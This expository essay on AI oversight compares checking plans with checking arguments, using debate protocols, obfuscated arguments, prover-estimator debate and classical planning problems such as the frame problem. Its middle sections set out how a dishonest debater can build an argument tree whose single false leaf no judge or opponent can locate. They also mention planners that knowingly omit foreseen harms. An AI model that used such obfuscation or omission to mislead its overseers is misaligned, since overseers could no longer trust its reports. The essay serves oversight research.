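# How Checking a Plan Step by Step Differs from Checking an Argument Step by Step

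## What a step claims in an argument and what it does in a plan

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Several proposals start from the observation that a person who cannot follow a whole answer may still follow any one small piece of it. Their designers split a long argument repeatedly until each part is small enough to judge directly. This splitting is called decomposition, and a part that is not split further is a leaf. The judge is the person who evaluates a leaf, or a model that stands in for that person.

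*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method. Two AIs argue over an answer by taking turns making short statements, and a weaker judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The paper offered debate as a way to settle "a question or proposed action", so its scope included plans from the start. Its formal results, though, are about statements that are true or false. The steps of a plan change the world, and what each step does depends on when it happens and what happened before it. It is an open question whether a reviewer can trust a piece-by-piece check of a plan as far as a piece-by-piece check of an argument. Answering it begins with defining what a piece is in each case.

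### An argument about a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a symbolic structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Premises can have premises of their own, so a long argument forms a tree of claims in which the lower ones are meant to establish the higher ones. Here is a very small tree. Its conclusion is that 5,040 is divisible by 60, and it rests on four lemmas:

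- 5,040 is divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 9.
- It is divisible by 4, because its last two digits make 40.
- It is divisible by 5, because it ends in 0.
- Any number divisible by 3, 4 and 5 is divisible by their product, because no two of the three share a factor larger than 1.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The premises are true, so the argument is also sound. Four people could check the four lemmas independently, in any order and a year apart, and the check would be as reliable as if one person had done it all.

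Validity has a consequence that matters a great deal for oversight. Put 5,010 in place of 5,040 and the conclusion becomes false, so at least one lemma must be false too. It is the one about 4, since 10 is not a multiple of 4. A reader who goes through every lemma is certain to meet the error. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who tested debate with human debaters on physics questions, drew their trees on the same principle. In the trees of Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a flaw can sit in one of two places: an answer at some node is wrong, or the answers below a node do not imply the answer above it. (They also found that a dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", a tree so large that both sides know it contains a flaw and neither can find it.)

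Deductive arguments are also monotonic, which means that adding a premise never stops the conclusion from following. For example, if we add that 5,040 is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7, it still follows that 5,040 is divisible by 60. Most arguments that a judge of AI systems would see are probably looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many researchers regard everyday reasoning as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. The comparison with plans therefore has to hold for these looser arguments as well as for deductive ones like the number example.

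### A weekend at a hospital

The standard vocabulary for plans comes from STRIPS, a planning program written for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning problem by a starting state, a set of available actions and a goal. A state is everything true of the world at a given moment that affects what an action will do. The program describes a state as a collection of logical sentences, such as "the robot is at *a*" and "box B is at *b*".

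Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible or to have its intended effect. Its effects are listed as the sentences it makes true and the sentences that may no longer be true afterwards. To push a box from *m* to *n*, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. The push deletes those two facts and adds that both are at *n*. A plan is an ordered set of actions that turns the starting state into one where the goal holds.

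STRIPS, one of the first planners, already kept checking an argument separate from checking a plan. It uses a theorem prover only within a single state, to find out whether an action's precondition holds there or whether the program has reached the goal. A separate search handles the move from one state to the next. Fikes and Nilsson separated proof from search because an earlier program, which relied on theorem proving for everything, could solve only trivial problems.

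An invented hospital has a five-step plan to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one over a weekend.

| Step | What must hold first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | The new system has room for them | The new system holds the records as they stood when copying began | The new system is empty |
| Check the copy | Copying has finished | Staff know whether the copying was accurate | Staff are unsure about the copying |
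| Stop entries in the old system | Wards have paper forms | The old records no longer change | Wards can write in the old system |
| Switch the wards | The new system holds every current record | Wards read and write in the new system | Wards depend on the old system |
| Erase the old system | No record exists only there | The old machines are free for other use | The old system holds the records |

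### Where the two come apart

Whether the plan works depends on the order of its steps, and the order in the table is a bad one. Suppose copying starts at six on Friday evening and entries stop at noon on Saturday. At two in the morning, a nurse records in the old system that a patient reacted badly to penicillin. The copying was accurate, so it passes the check. Entries stop on time, the wards switch, and on Sunday a technician erases the only record of the reaction. If the hospital stops entries before it copies, no entry is missed, but the wards have to work on paper for many more hours.

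An added step can do the same kind of damage, which makes plans non-monotonic in a stronger sense than everyday reasoning. An extra action changes the facts themselves, whereas new information about a patient may change only what a doctor ought to believe. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), who designed STRIPS, pointed out in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that their program selected useful actions only by what they would add, so it might choose one that deleted something the rest of the solution needed.

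What a step does also depends on the state in which it happens. The command "Erase the old system" destroys every record the hospital has if it is run on Friday, but only frees some disks if it is run on Sunday, after a complete copy. A step can sometimes be carried out even when its precondition is false. A robot standing in the wrong place cannot push the box, but an administrator with the right password can erase the system before the copy is complete. A reviewer who sees only the erasure step therefore cannot judge it without a description of the state that the other four steps will have produced.

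The logician Jean-Yves Girard made this contrast precise. In ordinary logic, if A is true and A implies B, then B follows and A remains true. *Linear Logic* (2010) calls this perfect for mathematics but wrong for real life, where implication is causal and using it changes the conditions it started from. The lemma about divisibility by 3 stays true however many proofs use it, but "The old system holds the records", which justifies the copying on Friday, is false by Sunday night.

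A defender of step-by-step checking can reasonably reply that each claim should include the state the plan has reached. "After the first four steps, every record in the old system is also in the new one" is true or false like any lemma, and a judge can check such claims in any order. In the hospital's case this claim is false, and a reviewer who followed the records hour by hour would see that. This approach works to the extent that the description of the state is accurate. It also makes every claim the judge checks a prediction, because none of those states exists yet when the review takes place on Thursday.

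Plan steps also have effects that nobody listed. Suppose the laboratory's machines send blood results straight to the old system, and the command that stops entries by nurses also blocks those results. That effect appears nowhere in the table. STRIPS dealt with this problem by assuming that an action changes only what its two lists mention. The 1993 retrospective adds that the program allowed one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed except through the plan. A hospital violates all of these conditions on an ordinary night, since patients arrive and nurses write while the copying runs. A reader checking an arithmetic proof doesn't have this problem, because working through the lemma about 4 doesn't change the lemma about 5.

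Finally, carrying out a step has consequences. A mathematician who doubts a lemma can work through it again and lose only time. A hospital that wants to know whether its wards can manage with the new system has to run at least some of them on it, with patients in the beds, and after the erasure it cannot go back. In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish the operator, which changes a description while the program is planning, from the action routine, which moves the robot. A reviewer of the hospital's plan reads descriptions of steps, as in the operators, but patients are affected when staff carry the steps out.

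Carrying out a step takes money and risk, but it also provides information. Fikes and Nilsson recalled that when the robot Shakey carried out its plans, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had predicted. Most earlier work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that a move has the effects given in its description. Fikes and Nilsson wrote an execution monitor for the robot. For each point in the plan, the monitor worked backwards from the goal and the preconditions of later steps to collect a "kernel" of facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each step, it looked for a kernel that held, and then continued, repeated a failed step, skipped one that had become unnecessary, or called for a new plan.

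For the hospital, the kernel just before the erasure would include the condition that every old record is also in the new system. A technician who tested that condition on Sunday would find the missing penicillin note while the old system still held it. Saturday's accuracy check would not have found it, because that check tests a narrower condition.

### Why the review of plans matters for AI

Some designs for the safe use of very capable AI rely mainly on this kind of review. Eric Drexler contrasted the usual picture of a single agent that plans and acts for itself with what he called an open agency. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with their goals, and the models produce a variety of plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help select one, and most are discarded. Task-oriented agents with budgets and deadlines carry out the chosen plan in increments, while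 independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler had in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug.

Drexler stressed that these are roles, and that the same powerful model could fill any of them. Safety is supposed to come from separating the roles, limiting the size of each action, and keeping plans as documents outside the model that wrote them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, Drexler leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI advisers that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. He says little in either text about how those humans and advisers would recognise a plan like the hospital's, in which every step looks reasonable. He acknowledges that people can interpret plan descriptions only "with caveats", and he suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. That rule would catch a vague plan but not the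 hospital's, which is quite clear.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are. They were concerned with misalignment, where the model can foresee a bad result and knows that people would object, rather than with incompetence. In the hospital example, the requirement covers an AI planner that knows Friday night's entries will vanish and leaves this out, but it does not help with a planner that never noticed. The requirement is also hard to train for where nobody knows the right answer, since the training will tend to reward whatever sounds plausible to the supervisor.

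*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that many current AI agent systems treat a model's output as a command to execute. It proposes a layer that intercepts each output, treats it as a proposal and tests it against fixed policies before anything is executed. A policy against deleting records that exist nowhere else would save the penicillin note, if the layer could identify those records. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that classical planners searched within a model of the world that somebody had specified for them, whereas today's agents make up their course of action as they go and have to decide while acting what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible. A reviewer of such an agent may therefore never have a complete plan to check, like the table with five rows.

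On one view, a plan is an argument whose conclusion is that these steps, taken from this state, will lead to the goal. The reviewer then faces a harder version of the obfuscated-arguments problem, with more leaves and less certainty about each. On another view, a plan's dependence on state and order changes what a leaf is, so the reviewer has a different problem. It carries risks that readers of proofs don't face, but it also allows remedies they don't have, such as carrying out one step and looking at the result. The evidence for choosing between these views comes from formal work on debate and planning, the history of very long mathematical proofs, forecasters' records, controlled experiments with people and models as reviewers, and plans that people carried out.

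## Formal theory: how debate checks a large argument, and how a flaw can be hidden in it

### The debate game

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, the two players, Alice and Bob, can be copies of the same model. Each states an answer, then they argue, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each player should get better at finding flaws in the other's argument.

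Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose it if the debate stopped there. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering every consideration. The judge can rely on that line because either player would have taken a different one if it had served them better. This depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

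To find out how much such a judge could supervise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Alone, it can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If an AI also supplies evidence for its answer, the algorithm can handle the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. An opponent's reply to the evidence extends the range again, as does each further exchange. They proved that with a polynomial number of moves, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

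The proof is short because a textbook result puts every PSPACE problem into the form of a game. The answer is yes exactly when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which a quick final check succeeds. Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values. If the answer is yes, Alice has a good move at every turn, whatever Bob does.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She adds that 11 of them are below 32, which is true. The judge subtracts and finds that her claim requires 8 primes between 32 and 63. There are only 7, so Bob disputes that half. Alice now has to divide her 8 between 32–47 and 48–63, and she says there are four in each. The lower range has four, but the upper one has only three, so Bob disputes the upper one. After six halvings, only one number is left, and Alice has to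 claim that 49 is prime. Bob wins when the judge divides 49 by 7 and sees that it isn't.

The judge has done some addition and subtraction and tested whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute over all the numbers of up to 100 digits would take about 332 halvings. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cited for counting primes among n-bit numbers takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, far too many for the judge or Bob to carry out in practice. But the theorem gives both players unlimited computing power, and Bob needs it because at every halving he has to know which half Alice has miscounted.

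The same halving checks a simulation. Alice says what state the simulated system will be in after n steps and after n/2 steps. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. A simulation of a million steps takes about 20 halvings.

This is the closest the PSPACE argument comes to checking a plan, since each stretch of a simulation begins in the state where the previous one ended. But Alice has to write down the complete state at each midpoint, so it must be small enough for her to do that. For the hospital moving its patient records, this could mean listing every record, paper form and pending blood test at noon on Saturday. The simulation must also be deterministic, because a player allowed to choose the outcomes of chance events can make an absurd result look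 plausible step by step.

### Amplification and factored cognition

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand an earlier proposal, iterated amplification. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question splits it into sub-questions, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Barnes described the next stage on the podcast AXRP (2021). The person puts sub-questions to the improved model, and a new model learns to imitate the two of them working together. This new model in effect imitates a tree two levels deep. After many repetitions, a single model should match what a very large tree of people would produce, each doing one small piece of the work.

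The factored cognition hypothesis is the idea that such a tree could answer hard questions. In Barnes and Christiano's version, for many questions that a model can answer correctly, there is an argument for the answer in which a person could follow every step, though the whole argument may be far too long to read. The model may instead have reached its answer through shortcuts that it learned from data and that no person would understand.

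Amplification needs somebody to ask the right sub-questions at each node of the tree, whereas in debate the opponent decides where to look. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a two-move debate can find the best of a thousand, while amplification needs a tree of comparisons about ten levels deep. Irving and colleagues still expected the two methods to have similar power in theory, because PSPACE can be defined equivalently in terms of long games or deep recursion.

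### A flaw that exists but that nobody can find

Both methods rely on the fact that if a conclusion is false, the tree beneath it contains at least one false leaf or invalid inference. The divisibility example illustrated this, and it can be proved for trees of any size. Suppose every leaf is true and every inference is valid. Then the claims directly above the leaves are true, so the claims above those are true, and so on up to the conclusion, which therefore cannot be false.

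In 2018, Irving and colleagues imagined using debate to check a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge had never studied. Alice says Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob says it follows from an earlier theorem, and they argue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check it without knowing what the words mean. If Alice loses this point, she cannot move on to another lemma, because she has said this one is the first mistake.

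The story assumes that Alice knows which lemma is wrong, but the proof about trees shows only that there is an error somewhere. If a tree has a million leaves and one of them is false, a player who knows the right branch at each fork reaches it in 20 choices, while a player who guesses reaches it in about one debate in a million. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players have unlimited computing power.

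Barnes and Christiano ran into the difficulty when they had people debate physics questions, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They had already found ways to stop several simpler tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement early on and later settling on whichever meaning was convenient. They countered that trick with cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the model when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate. For players with unlimited computing power, cross-examination expanded the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which allows proofs of exponential length.

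Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but not a debater who keeps to one story containing an error that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano could construct such a story for every physics question they were studying. In their method, the debater supports an answer with a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be strong enough to support the answer once the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After several rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false claims that the judge is letting them assume.

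They also gave a version in formal logic, where the error can be traced exactly. Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each of which has an even chance of being true as far as either player can tell. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. She supports the first claim with two leaves that mention B, and the second with two leaves that mention C. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, which gives the following results.

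| Leaf | The leaf is false when |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four conditions holds, so exactly one leaf is false, and each leaf has a one in four chance of being false. Every inference in the tree is valid. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that a false leaf exists, but he can't name it without knowing whether A is true and then, depending on A, whether B or C is true. Alice can split each leaf again in the same way. After 20 levels there are over a million leaves, and any leaf the judge opens is almost certain to be true.

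Their arithmetical example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims is false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. In the dispute over the primes below 64, the same kind of halving worked because Bob could count the primes in each half.

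Obfuscation is hard to deal with because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every one of their parts. A dishonest Bob can say that Alice's correct argument contains a mistake he can't find, which is also what an honest Bob would say about a false one. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly if it is dishonest too. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect RSA-2048 itself to fool anyone, since the honest side can explain that a mistake in a short proof about primality would be much easier to spot than a missing factor. They saw no comparable giveaway in the physics trees. Two of the honest trees they drew had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

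They concluded that if the honest player has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that player could have verified with its own resources. This reduces the power of debate from the complexity classes PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is roughly the class of problems where the whole proof is short enough to write down and check. The discussion under their post extends the problem to amplification, where a question may be split into a tree of subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. An observer can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

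The experimental evidence covers only one subject and human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano hadn't tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. Even so, researchers who want to rely on debate have taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, and that argument requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

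### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to give up the recursion. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of the method, gives two guarantees for it. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is, and an honest player needs only slightly more computing power than the task itself requires, even if the opponent uses far more. Bob can find a flaw because every step is written down in a form he can check.

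In the explanation's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks and measured exam results, and then analyse the data. Alice records a verdict on every study, Bob disputes one verdict, and the judge reads one study. The instructions are a plan in the everyday sense, but each step only reads papers or does calculations on them, so no step can alter a study that a later step needs. The plan is like an argument in this respect, and the guarantee covers plans of this kind.

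The method can require a very long transcript. A model may answer a question quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version in steps that people can judge could be as long as the training data. Letting Alice cite the results of her shortcuts and expand only the one that Bob disputes would save a great deal of work, but it would make obfuscation possible again. Alice could write down answers to sub-questions that neither player can answer, with exactly one of them wrong, and Bob would have to go through them all to find it.

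*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob challenge Alice to solve related problems in which he has secretly planted solutions. If she cannot solve them, the judge has reason to doubt that she could solve her own. The idea works in some examples and fails in others.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply, which keeps the recursion and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find the bug can often still say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. A debate runs as follows.

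1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's distribution picks one combination. If that combination makes the claim above true or false in the direction Alice predicted, she gains, and otherwise she loses. On average she gains only if Bob's new numbers disagree with his old one in the way she said.
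5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the number in dispute. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, the human judge decides a leaf, and this verdict replaces Bob's numbers in the comparison.

Treating the four leaves of the logic example as a single split shows why this helps. Bob says F has probability zero, then gives a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations in which exactly one leaf is false. Each combination leaves F without support, so his numbers are consistent and Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She picks a leaf, which Bob considers 75% likely to be true. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.25 when the judge finds the leaf true, which happens in three cases out of four, and loses 0.75 otherwise. Her average gain is therefore zero, as it is if she says 75% is too high. She knows no more than Bob about where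 the flaw is, so she can't catch him in an error.

The same defence can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose she makes a correct argument with 100 sub-claims, all of which have to be true. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is false, and that each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being the single false one. His probabilities are again consistent with each other. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but he is off by only 0.01 on any one sub-claim. Alice can therefore win only 0.01 from him at the leaf.

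Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, and measure this with a number ρ. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the claim above has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable split. The correct argument with 100 necessary parts has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part can be enough to make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

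The paper's example is whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that the drug works. The majority disappears only when 100 of those 400 are worthless, leaving 300 that support the drug and 300 that don't. Picking the 100 at random keeps each favourable study's chance of failing as low as possible, at one in four. An error probability of one quarter per study can therefore overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion had required all 600 studies to be right, ρ would have been 600.

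This definition corrects an earlier version of the paper, whose main theorem had an error that came from defining stability through conditional probabilities. In the protocol as *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) first described it, Bob could make his estimate for each sub-claim depend on the truth of the ones before it. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each sub-claim is wrong taken on its own. The condition now has to hold however the errors are correlated, including when exactly 100 favourable studies fail every time. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and repaired the error.

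The corrected theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every sub-claim in her tree and all the splits are ρ-stable. In a debate d levels deep, she can then secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. Soundness means that Alice can't gain by being dishonest. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Soundness holds even when her arguments are unstable, so instability doesn't help a dishonest player. It does make the protocol less useful, because an honest player whose only arguments are unstable will lose.

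Stability also determines how many debates training needs. The difference in payoff between honesty and lying shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level, so training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to detect it. If Bob chose sub-claims at random, training would need about q^d. A true claim that depends on all of its q sub-claims has ρ = q, so for arguments built that way the protocol has no advantage over random search. The amount of computation Bob needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. The drug example explains stability well, but its 600 sub-claims would require too much computation to run as a single round.

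The guarantees concern averages over many questions, so a judge can still get an individual question wrong. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so training still has to find him. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving said that the two players must have similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people are systematically biased, since Alice could write her sub-claims to exploit the bias, and Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

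### How much the new protocol settles

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote under the same post that it should not be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on splitting. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge could stay safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments with the same structure. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples that she and Christiano had given. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

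Irving agreed. He wanted more experiments with human participants and better datasets of possibly obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since the original one had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related protocols, disagreed slightly. He thought most people who knew about obfuscation would not have seen it as a problem of completeness alone, and that the result should be significant news to them.

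The 2026 paper supports Barnes's point about the examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. So the practical value of the result depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody knows. The 2025 post reported a proof that stable arguments exist wherever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but a judge would then have to recognise whether the pieces are independent. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have chosen poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments by drawing on more independent evidence.

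Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the hope that the questions that matter fall into two groups. Prover-estimator debate would check scientific conclusions drawn from noisy evidence. Mathematical proofs, which fail if one lemma fails, would be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. It describes a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

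They call this move cross-examination too, although it is closer to pointing at a line in a transcript than to questioning a saved copy of a debater. They applied it to the judge's own reasoning to prove that, for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. A judge can't do much better, since any answer that depends on the whole question requires reading at least that many.

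Both players in this model have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate to name. The result shows that the judge's reading time need not limit debate, even on very hard problems. It does not solve the problem of obfuscation, because a Bob with limited computing power may still be unable to find the gate.

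## Formal theory: describing what an action changes, leaves alone and requires

A judge can settle a dispute about one gate of a circuit because a fixed rule determines the gate's output from only its two inputs. The steps of a plan don't come with rules like that, so before anyone can check whether the state after a step follows from the state before it, somebody has to write down what the step changes, leaves alone and requires. AI researchers have worked on how to do this since the 1960s.

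In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would act on a plan once it had proved that the plan would work. They also imagined a simpler program that is close to a reviewer of plans, the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". An experimenter gives it a proof that a plan will reach its goal. The program checks the proof step by step and carries out the plan if the proof holds, but it never looks for a plan itself.

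The proofs are about situations. In the notation of later textbooks, S₀ is the starting situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The hospital that moves its records over a weekend is in do(switch, do(copy, S₀)) once it has copied the records and then switched the wards. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2003) explains that a situation is a history, so the same two actions in the other order lead to a different situation, even if nobody could tell the results apart. This notation, the situation calculus, is an exact version of the reply that every claim about a plan should include the state the plan has reached. Like a lemma, a claim about do(switch, do(copy, S₀)) is permanently true or false.

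### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can get into conversation with a friend by looking up a number and dialling it. They assumed that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the book lists the friend, and that the friend is at home. The proof failed because these premises did not rule out the possibility that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear or send the friend out of the house. They had to add the premise that the caller still has the telephone and the friend is still at home after the number is looked up, and they admitted that this was "quite ad hoc".

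A longer plan needs many more such premises, which they called frame axioms. With n actions and m changeable facts, there might be m × n of them, or 10,000 for 100 actions and 100 facts. Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025) puts the worst case at 20,000, because each fact needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Nearly all of them state things nobody would think to mention. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door or when Canada elects a new Prime Minister. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy later defined the frame problem as the problem of avoiding having to state everything that doesn't change.

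Suppose the hospital's old machines also run a shared login service, which pharmacists must sign in through before they can release drugs. The new records system has its own logins, so the people planning the move never thought about the pharmacy's. If they had written out every frame axiom, one would have been "Erasing the old system leaves the pharmacy's logins working." The technician who looks after the login service would have noticed that this is false. The five-row table contains no such sentence because the planners followed the STRIPS convention that a step changes only what its row mentions.

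### Assuming that things stay as they are

People rarely think about frame axioms. They assume that a fact persists unless they have reason to think otherwise, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express this rule because its exceptions are open-ended, so in the 1980s several researchers developed logics with defaults, which are conclusions that a reasoner may draw as long as nothing contradicts them. For example, a student who normally meets an adviser on Thursdays can conclude that they will meet next Thursday, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing that the adviser will be away.

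McCarthy proposed to handle persistence this way. Every fact survives every event unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event, and the logic accepts no more abnormalities than the other axioms force on it. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on a very small story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. They used four axioms:

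1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun makes the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to staying alive.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event is still true after the event.

Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots another person. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded and the victim should die. Hanks and McDermott found that two versions of the story fit the axioms equally well.

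| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended version | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead |
| Unintended version | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive |

Each version contains exactly one abnormality. In the intended one, the person stops being alive when shot. In the unintended one, the gun stops being loaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing. Neither version's abnormality can be removed, so the logic doesn't favor either version, and it follows only that the person ends up alive or dead. The same thing happened in all three default logics they examined.

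The intended version comes from assuming that things are normal in order of time, starting with the loading. Someone who starts from the end and assumes that the shot is normal has to conclude that the gun became unloaded earlier. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had each proposed a logic that could give earlier events priority. Hanks and McDermott replied that this preference was then the real theory, and that researchers had to justify it on other grounds before writing it into the logic. The preference isn't always right, either. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

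The problem is in the rule for filling in what the four axioms leave out, so a reviewer who read the axioms one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

### Listing every cause of change

Reiter (1991) returned to classical logic in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, subtitled "a simple solution (sometimes)". *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with a 1987 forerunner, which lists the actions that could explain a change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. Reiter's method applies this idea to every changeable fact F in three steps.

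1. Collect every way in which an action can make F true into one condition, γ⁺, and every way in which an action can make F false into another, γ⁻.
2. Assume that both lists are complete.
3. Combine them into a single axiom: F(do(a, s)) ⟺ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

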